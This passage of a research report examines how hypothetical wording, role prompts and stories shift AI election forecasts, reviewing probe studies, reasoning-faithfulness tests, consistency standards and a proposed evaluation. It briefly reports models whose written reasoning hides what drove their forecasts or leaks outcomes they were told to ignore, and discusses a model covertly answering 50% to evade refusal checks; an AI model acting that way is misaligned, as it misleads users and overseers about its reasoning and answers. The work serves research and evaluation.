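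The researchers also checked how firmly the models held these beliefs by having them assert a claim in character and then replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama models trained on a persona defended its false beliefs 14.2% of the time and statements that were true in both eras 64.9% of the time. When a false claim was one the persona would have rejected, they defended it only 0.5% of the time. Chatbots often back down when a user pushes back, but that habit should affect true claims too, so it can't explain the gap. The models often withdrew the claim while staying in character. The Llama model trained on bad medical advice defended 56% of the false claims it was tested on.

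These results suggest that a role prompt changes what a model writes about an election far more than it changes the model's stored facts about polls and past results. The model's underlying forecast could still change, because it depends on which facts the model uses and how it weighs them. Playing a partisan pollster could change both without making the model represent any false statement as true.

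### Long conversations and finished stories

Role-play had a much larger effect in another experiment. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B a pre-written conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Their probe then scored wrong answers to questions about those topics as more factual than right ones, while its scores for basic science questions hardly changed. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the scores shifted back and forth with the side the model was playing.

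Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. The readings barely moved after a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model being tested. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts less when the pretence is explicit. They tried only two stories, neither about politics.

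They also asked their questions after the story had ended, whereas in Lu's experiment the forecast was a line in the script. A reading taken mid-story could reflect the plot. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that the activations of four models carry information about what kinds of event will come next in a story. Halfway through an election-night scene, a model's activations may therefore show which result the story will end with, even if the model would give that result a low probability when asked directly.

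The studies by Sturgeon and Lampinen use different models, probes and lengths of role-play, so they don't necessarily conflict. The choice of probe can matter a great deal. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected false answers that models gave in roles such as a flat-earther or a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, who was asked, for example, whether British law permits only one political party. Most earlier probes could distinguish these answers from the true answers of an ordinary assistant. But many did worse when both answers followed the same role prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated which answer was false. For Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

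Many of these probes had partly been detecting whether an answer followed instructions. In another test, where the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it, all but one of the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answer as the true one. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to answer falsely. It reached 0.98 on Llama even when both answers came after the same role prompt. The activations still differed between true and false answers during role-play, although several of the earlier probes had missed the difference.

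This suggests that a short role prompt leaves a model's factual knowledge largely intact. Long conversations may be different. Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on instructions to answer falsely, and its readings still reversed. Someone who adds one line to a prompt has more reason to assume that the model's underlying estimate is unchanged than someone who spends an hour building up a fictional pollster before asking about the Senate.

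### From impossible events to unlikely ones

An election forecast estimates how likely an outcome is, and truth probes are not designed to measure likelihood. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring it in *Is This Just Fantasy?*. They looked for differences in activations between sentences about probable events (chilling a drink with ice), improbable ones (with snow), impossible ones (with fire) and inconceivable ones (with yesterday). They paired nearly identical sentences from different categories, subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's, and averaged the results over many pairs. This gave them a direction for each contrast, and they could then measure how far a new sentence lay along it.

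In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted sentences at least as well as the probability the model assigned to their words, and often much better. The table shows how well each method, applied to Gemma-2-9B, predicted the share of people who would call an event possible.

| "Someone is about to stay awake for..." | People who said it was possible | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
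|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The direction in a model's activations that separated probable from improbable events also correlated well with people's ratings of how likely the events were. The activations therefore contain graded information about plausibility that the probabilities the model assigns to text don't always reflect. This is a reason to distrust forecasts based on how likely a model is to write a particular ending.

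Political forecasts need much finer distinctions, though. A Democratic Senate and a Republican Senate were both ordinary possibilities in October 2026, and the experiment doesn't show that these directions could distinguish a 72% chance from a 28% one. Lepori and colleagues also tested each sentence on its own, without a role or story before it.

### Probes trained on forecasts

Nobody could have trained a truth probe on the Senate result in October 2026, because nobody yet knew whether the statement "Democrats will win the Senate" was true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label, "neither", for statements that a model has too little support to treat as true or false. Three labels suit statements about the future better than two, but a 50% forecast and a 72% forecast could both be labeled "neither".

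Researchers can instead use past questions whose outcomes they know but the model doesn't. The label then records what happened, not how likely it was. Among events with a 72% chance, about 72% get the label 1 and the rest get 0. A classifier fitted to many such labels will learn to output something close to a probability.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes in roughly this way. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answered questions about real events in a few words and stated its confidence. The probe then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time.

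The title suggests that the model had knowledge it didn't report, but the evidence for this is weak in this model. The probe was no better than the stated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (both had an AUROC of about 0.76). A simple table that converted each stated confidence to a corrected one, such as 93% to 70%, might have corrected much of the miscalibration without looking inside the model.

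The result for GLM-4.5-Air is stronger. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for its stated confidence, so its activations contained useful information that was missing from its stated confidence. But the researchers had trained the probe on almost 12,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong. The probe may have learned which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong, and the model may never have used that information in its forecasts. So a probe that beats a stated forecast doesn't prove that the model had a better forecast than the one it stated.

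Sarfati and colleagues asked all their questions directly, and Sturgeon and von Klinski used statements and questions with known answers. Neither group tested whether a role changes a model's internal estimate of a future event. At most, their results make it plausible that when a model playing a fictional pollster says 45%, a different estimate can still be read inside the model. Outsiders also can't run this kind of test on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies don't publish the weights.

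### Whether written reasoning shows where a forecast came from

A user without access to activations might look for the model's own estimate in the reasoning it writes before its answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested how far that reasoning reflects the forecast by removing one news article at a time from the prompt. The stated probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, but in 107 of those (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary runs. They compared only the wording, so they may have missed small but important changes in meaning.

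The model's reasoning more often showed when false information had influenced its answer. When the researchers added one misleading article to each prompt, the model followed and cited it on 81% of questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

The model may also settle much of its forecast before it starts reasoning. When the researchers made a larger version answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, and full reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Even at its most consistent setting, the 8B model gave its most common answer only 66% of the time. If the larger model varies about as much, skipping the reasoning changed its answer little more often than running it again would have.

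A model can also keep to a role in its reasoning but not in its forecast. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), researchers told models to forecast events as if they didn't know the outcomes, which were in their training data. Models trained to reason at length were the best at writing reasoning that fit this instruction, yet their forecasts differed most from those made without knowledge of the outcomes. Telling a model to forget who won is therefore not enough to test hypothetical framings on past elections, even if its reasoning never mentions the result.

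## What consistency standard models should meet, and how to test it

Outsiders can't inspect the activations of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so any standard for their forecasts must be checkable from their replies. A standard could require the same probability for every wording of a question, the same willingness to answer each wording, equal treatment of the political parties, or only accuracy. A model could meet any of the first three without helping anyone.

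### The same probability for the same question

Suppose one user asks how likely Democrats are to win the Senate and gets 60%, while another adds "hypothetically" and gets 80%. The extra word tells the model nothing about the race, so the 20-point gap is pure loss. If the two forecasts are a and b, their midpoint is m, the gap between them is d and the outcome is o, then

[(a − o)² + (b − o)²] / 2 = (m − o)² + (d/2)²

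The left side is the average Brier score of the two answers. The right side is the Brier score of their midpoint, plus a penalty. For 60% and 80%, the penalty is 0.01, whoever wins the Senate. This is a good argument for the standard because it holds even when nobody knows which answer was better.

The argument is also modest, because a nine-point gap worsens the average score by only 0.002. A developer could also close the gap in a way that makes the forecasts worse, such as by having the model answer 50% to every question. If the model had told both users 60%, their average score after the Democrats' win would have worsened from 0.10 to 0.16.

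A workable standard would require a model's forecasts for two wordings of the same question to differ by no more than its forecasts for one wording differ across repeated runs. Requiring identical forecasts would be too strict, because a model's answers vary even when the wording doesn't. The standard would apply to paraphrases and to questions labeled as hypothetical. A conditional question can have a different correct answer from the unconditional one, so those forecasts need only be consistent under the rules of probability.

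OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, similarly requires them to ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar cases. In OpenAI's example, a model that gives a proof of the Pythagorean theorem 5 out of 5 when the student is called Mike should not give the same proof 4.5 when the student is called Maria. OpenAI wrote this rule mainly to prevent discrimination between people, but it also applies to forecasts, because the word "hypothetically" in a question has no bearing on who will win a Senate race.

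### The same willingness to answer

Labeling a question hypothetical should not change whether a model answers it. The model should decline both versions if the forecast is harmful and answer both if it isn't. Declining only the direct question protects no one, since it withholds the forecast only from people who don't know to add the label.

A model that refuses every version of a question would also meet this standard, so the standard isn't sufficient by itself. It also shouldn't apply to every kind of hypothetical framing. A model that won't forecast an election but will write a newsroom scene with an invented result is responding to two different requests, one for a prediction and one for fiction.

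A model could get around the standard by giving vague answers. For example, one instructed to avoid election forecasts could answer 50% every time without ever being recorded as refusing. OpenAI also has a rule that a model may not silently follow developer instructions that materially change a reply if this would mislead the user, unless the developer has explicitly marked those instructions as confidential. An invented 50% would mislead the user in a way that an open refusal would not.

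### Equal treatment when the parties trade places

Equal treatment is fairly simple to describe for opinions. A model that writes a long defence of one party's tax plan should write a comparable one for the other's. But a forecast should usually change when the parties are swapped. If Democrats have a 72% chance of winning the Senate, a model that also gives Republicans 72% is wrong.

A model's forecasts for two parties can differ, but it should answer as readily about one as about the other, with similar detail and caveats. If only two sides can win, the probabilities it gives them should add up to 100%. Claude 3 Haiku failed the first requirement because it estimated Trump's favourability but declined to estimate Harris's.

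The standard should not be so strict that a model must give the leader of an invented race the same chance when the party labels are swapped and the polls stay the same. A president's party tends to lose ground in midterm elections, so a forecaster might reasonably give a Democratic challenger a better chance in 2026 than a Republican with identical polls. Partisan bias would show up as forecasts that are too high for one party over many elections. One election year isn't enough to show it, because a polling error can push every forecast the same way. All ten chatbots in Wheeler's test expected too few Democratic governors, but that doesn't establish a Republican bias.

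### Accuracy, whatever the consistency

Accuracy is what makes a forecast useful, and it is the only one of the four standards that a model can't meet by refusing or by always answering 50%. If a model's forecasts score well, someone who only wants to know who will win might not care that two wordings produce slightly different numbers.

An average accuracy score can hide differences between framings. A model might score 0.12 on direct questions and 0.20 on labeled ones, and its overall score would depend on how many users asked each kind. Measuring accuracy also takes hundreds of resolved questions. An auditor can check consistency without knowing any outcomes, and so could have found the gap between 60% and 80% in October, before anyone voted.

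Developers should probably treat accuracy as the goal and the other three as early warnings. A gap between wordings shows that something is wrong with at least one answer. Developers should fix the gap by finding out which answer was better, rather than by forcing the two to agree.

### A request for a story deserves a story

These standards should not stop a model from writing fiction. If a user asks for a scene in which Republicans hold the Senate in a shock result, the model should write that result. Having a fictional newsreader explain base rates would make the scene worse without improving the model's forecasts. OpenAI likewise tells its models to comply with role-play and other creative requests "without attempting to impose an objective point of view".

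The condition is that the model doesn't present the story as a forecast. If the user then asks, "Is that what you expect to happen?", the model should leave the story and give the same probability it would have given to a direct question. It needn't add a disclaimer to every election-night scene. People do look for predictions in stories, whether or not they ask a follow-up, but constant disclaimers would be tiresome, and most people who ask for a scene know what they asked for. In 2024, ChatGPT announced a Labour victory before the vote. That was worse than a story without a disclaimer, because the user had asked for a fact and got something invented.

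A role prompt can be a request for either a forecast or a portrayal. "Answer as an expert superforecaster" is a request for the model's best forecast, so the first standard applies. "Answer as a veteran Republican pollster who thinks the polls are rigged" is a request for a portrayal. Lu's script prompt mixed the two, because the user wanted a real probability from fictional characters. Such a prompt gives a model little basis for choosing between the standards, so a user who wants a forecast would do better to ask for one directly.

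### Whether current rules cover forecasts

The rules that developers and the US government have published are close to these standards but do not settle what models should do. In its guidance on objectivity, OpenAI distinguishes factual questions, matters of personal preference, moral questions and creative requests. A forecast is closest to a factual question because it makes a claim about the world, but no source can yet confirm it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the Model Spec in August 2026 and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could matter for a question that begins "Suppose A wins".

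OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. A language model then grades the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without a valid reason. OpenAI holds that objectivity "should be invariant to prompt slant", and found that its models were least objective on strongly charged liberal prompts.

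OpenAI's test is close to a framing test, and it counts refusals against the model. But none of the five faults it checks for, and none of the example questions, concern forecasts. OpenAI also left out web search, which a current election forecast depends on. The design would still suit forecasts fairly well. A model should give the same probability for five slanted versions of "Will Democrats win the Senate?", and the election result would be a better basis for grading its answers than a language model's judgment.

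Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, and reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. These scores measure how well Claude treats each side, which is the third standard applied to opinions. Anthropic's test of whether Claude searches the web is closer to the first standard, because it used three wordings of each of more than 200 midterm questions. Opus searched 92% of the time overall, but Anthropic didn't publish how often it searched for some wordings of a question and not others. The misses could all come from 8% of questions, with no search for any wording, or be spread over about 24% of questions, with one wording of each answered from memory. In the second case, two users with the same question could receive forecasts based on different years' news.

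*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) applies two principles from an executive order by President Trump to the models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer truthfully when a user wants "factual information or analysis", and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. This exception seems to allow a partisan role prompt.

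Vought's memo doesn't mention forecasts, but a forecast is arguably a kind of analysis, and giving a probability acknowledges uncertainty more precisely than any caveat. However, a model that always answered 50% would also be acknowledging uncertainty, and the memo's two principles don't clearly rule that out. The closest the memo comes to a consistency test is suggesting that agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. It sets no pass mark for these tests, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

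Federal agencies have since taken slightly different approaches. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, dropped the ban on partisan judgements from its contract clause. The new clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity, and allows the government to run its own automated tests for bias and truthfulness. A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates that keep both original principles, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Neither Will nor Harper mentions any requirement about forecasts.

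A written rule wouldn't guarantee consistent forecasts. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models as judges to measure how well 16 models followed developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% compliance and did worse on the rule against political manipulation. The models are old now, but the gap between rules and behaviour is a reason to test forecasts directly.

### What reduces the effect of wording

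In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies for a related problem. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims, in which someone has to decide whether to act. One version of each scenario gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and another gave the chance of not succeeding, 40%. Seven models then gave their advice as yes, no or "uncertain".

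The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Only 0.6% of cases flipped between yes and no. Almost all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" to no when the prompt gave the chance of failure. The wording therefore mainly affected whether the model gave a definite answer. A study of election forecasts that counted only changes in the predicted winner would miss this kind of effect.

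To test remedies, the researchers rewrote 32 of the scenarios in conversational language and ran each prompt three times on three models. The two versions led to different recommendations 34.20% of the time. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them cut this to 22.83%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt cut it to 6.68%, about the same as the 7.12% disagreement between repeats of an identical prompt.

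That last figure is not very surprising, because once both prompts state both probabilities in the same way, little of the original difference between them remains. The instruction's much smaller effect may be the more useful finding. It suggests that telling a model to ignore the word "hypothetically" might not work very well either, and that removing the word from the prompt probably would.

A chatbot could first rewrite any request for a forecast in a standard form, such as "What is the probability that Democrats control the Senate after the November 2026 election, and what is the probability that they don't?" The model would answer that question, and the chatbot would give the user the figure. But the rewriting might delete something that matters, such as "if Democrats win the House". The numbers from this experiment also may not carry over to forecasting, because the scenarios gave the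 model the probabilities and a forecaster has to produce them. None of the scenarios was political. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can give stable but inappropriate advice.

Combining answers is another option. By the formula above, the midpoint of two forecasts always scores better than the two do on average, but it can score worse than the better one. Averaging a careful direct forecast with a figure from a film script would therefore be a poor idea. More elaborate methods of reconciling answers helped Yuan and colleagues only when they used a model trained for the task.

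### Scoring forecasts in simulated worlds

A forecast's score on a real election depends partly on luck, so it doesn't show how far the forecast was from the true probability. If the true chance of a Democratic Senate was 72%, a forecast of 60% was 12 points too low. Its Brier score was 0.16 because Democrats won, and would have been 0.36 had they lost.

Lee and colleagues avoid this with their simulated worlds. The share of a world's 1,000 replays in which an event happens is an estimate of its true probability, q, and a forecast f scores

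(f − q)²

The squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, q, is the part of the expected Brier score that the forecaster could have avoided. A forecast of 60% when q is 72% scores 0.0144, regardless of the outcome. The estimate of q has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points at 72%.

Squared error penalizes mistakes too lightly when an event has a chance of 5% or less. Forecasting 5% for something with a 1% chance gives a squared error of only 0.0016, although it overstates the risk fivefold. Lee and colleagues therefore use a logarithmic score for these events, and it showed that the models clearly overestimated them. In a city-building game, the true chance of the rare events averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Political forecasters often have to consider rare events, such as coups and invasions, and a question that dwells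 on such an event could make models overestimate it even more.

The method can also score answers to hypotheticals that can't be checked against history. For "if X happens", the researchers count only the replays in which X happened. This requires many replays, because if X happened in only 100 of the 1,000, the standard error can reach five percentage points. For "suppose someone brings X about", they make X happen in the simulation and replay it. In a disease simulation, they vaccinated 25%, 50% or 90% of the population on day 21 and counted the infections that followed.

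A researcher could give a model the same description of a simulated world, word the request as a direct question, a hypothetical or a story prompt, and measure exactly how much each wording distorts the forecast. This test would not show whether models suppress forecasts, because none of the three simulations includes an election and a model has no reason to hold back about an imaginary city. The models may also be too inaccurate at these tasks for a change in wording to reduce their accuracy much. On the strategy game's main yes-or-no questions, all 24 models did worse than a simple forecast based on how often similar events happened in other games.

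### A test that could settle the question

The missing study would put real political questions to models and score the answers once the events had resolved. The models mustn't know the outcomes, and telling them to forget doesn't work. Researchers could ask before the event and wait, or use events from after the end of a model's training and supply a fixed set of older articles. Every question would appear in five forms, each in a new chat with the same articles:

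- the direct question
- a neutral rewording, such as "Out of curiosity, how likely is it that..."
- the hypothetical label
- a role prompt, with a partisan pollster
- a narrative prompt, followed by a request for the model's own probability outside the story

The test needs a neutral rewording because any change to a prompt can shift the answer a little. To count as a framing effect, the shift from adding "hypothetically" has to be larger than the shift from adding "out of curiosity". Conditional questions need a separate analysis.

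Each form would have two versions, one asking about a Democratic win and one about a Republican win (or whichever parties are competing). In every form, the model would have the same room to reason and give its final probability in the same format, which would remove the main weakness of Lu's comparison. Researchers should also record how much reasoning the model actually did. Lee and colleagues requested the lowest available reasoning setting where they could, but note that this didn't equalise computing power across models.

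Every prompt needs several runs, perhaps five, to separate the framing gap from noise. The average squared difference between answers to two wordings includes both. Subtracting the average squared difference between repeats of the same wording leaves the gap:

gap² = (difference between wordings)² − (difference between repeats)²

If answers to two wordings typically differ by 10 points and answers to the same wording by 6, the framing gap is √(100 − 36), or 8 points. (The differences here are root mean squares, and the figure for repeats averages the squares for the two wordings.)

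Evaluations should report refusals in a separate table, by wording and by party, and compare accuracy only on questions that the model answered in both wordings. If the hypothetical label draws out suppressed forecasts, refusals should fall or answers near 50% should move, and the labeled answers should be more accurate on the shared questions. If the label distorts forecasts, the labeled answers should be less accurate. If it only produces more answers, refusals should fall and the answers to the shared questions should match across wordings, apart from noise.

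### How many questions the test needs

The number of questions depends on how much the difference in Brier score varies from one question to the next. If its standard deviation is s and the researchers want to detect an average difference of g, then the usual formula for 80% power at the 5% significance level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / g²

If s = 0.2 and g = 0.03, which is about the average loss in Lu's political stories, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.0009, or about 350 questions. "80% power" means that a study of this size would detect a real difference of 0.03 four times out of five.

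| Difference to detect | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 130 | 280 |
| 0.03 | 90 | 350 | 780 |
| 0.01 | 780 | 3,100 | 7,100 |

The value s = 0.2 is an assumption. When an event has a 50% chance of happening, a wording that moves the forecast by 20 percentage points produces a standard deviation of 0.2 from the randomness of the outcome alone. If the label usually moves forecasts by less, s would be smaller and so could the study. A pilot with 50 questions would give a rough estimate of s.

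Comparing four wordings with the direct question requires a stricter significance level, which raises the number of questions needed from 350 to about 500. If the model answers both wordings for only 60% of the questions, researchers need to start with about 830 to end up with 500. Elections also come in groups that share the same polling errors. If the questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to roughly 2,300.

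Lu had 158 political questions. The 435 US House races are a limited source of more, because most are safe seats where every sensible forecast is close to 0% or 100%, and the same national mood affects them all. A study of 2,300 questions would have to draw on several countries and probably several years.

The prompts would be easy to run. Five forms, two parties and five runs make 50 prompts per question, or 115,000 per model. By comparison, Cen and colleagues collected over 16 million responses in 2024. Refusal rates and framing gaps don't depend on who wins, so researchers could publish those within weeks and add the accuracy results as the elections take place.
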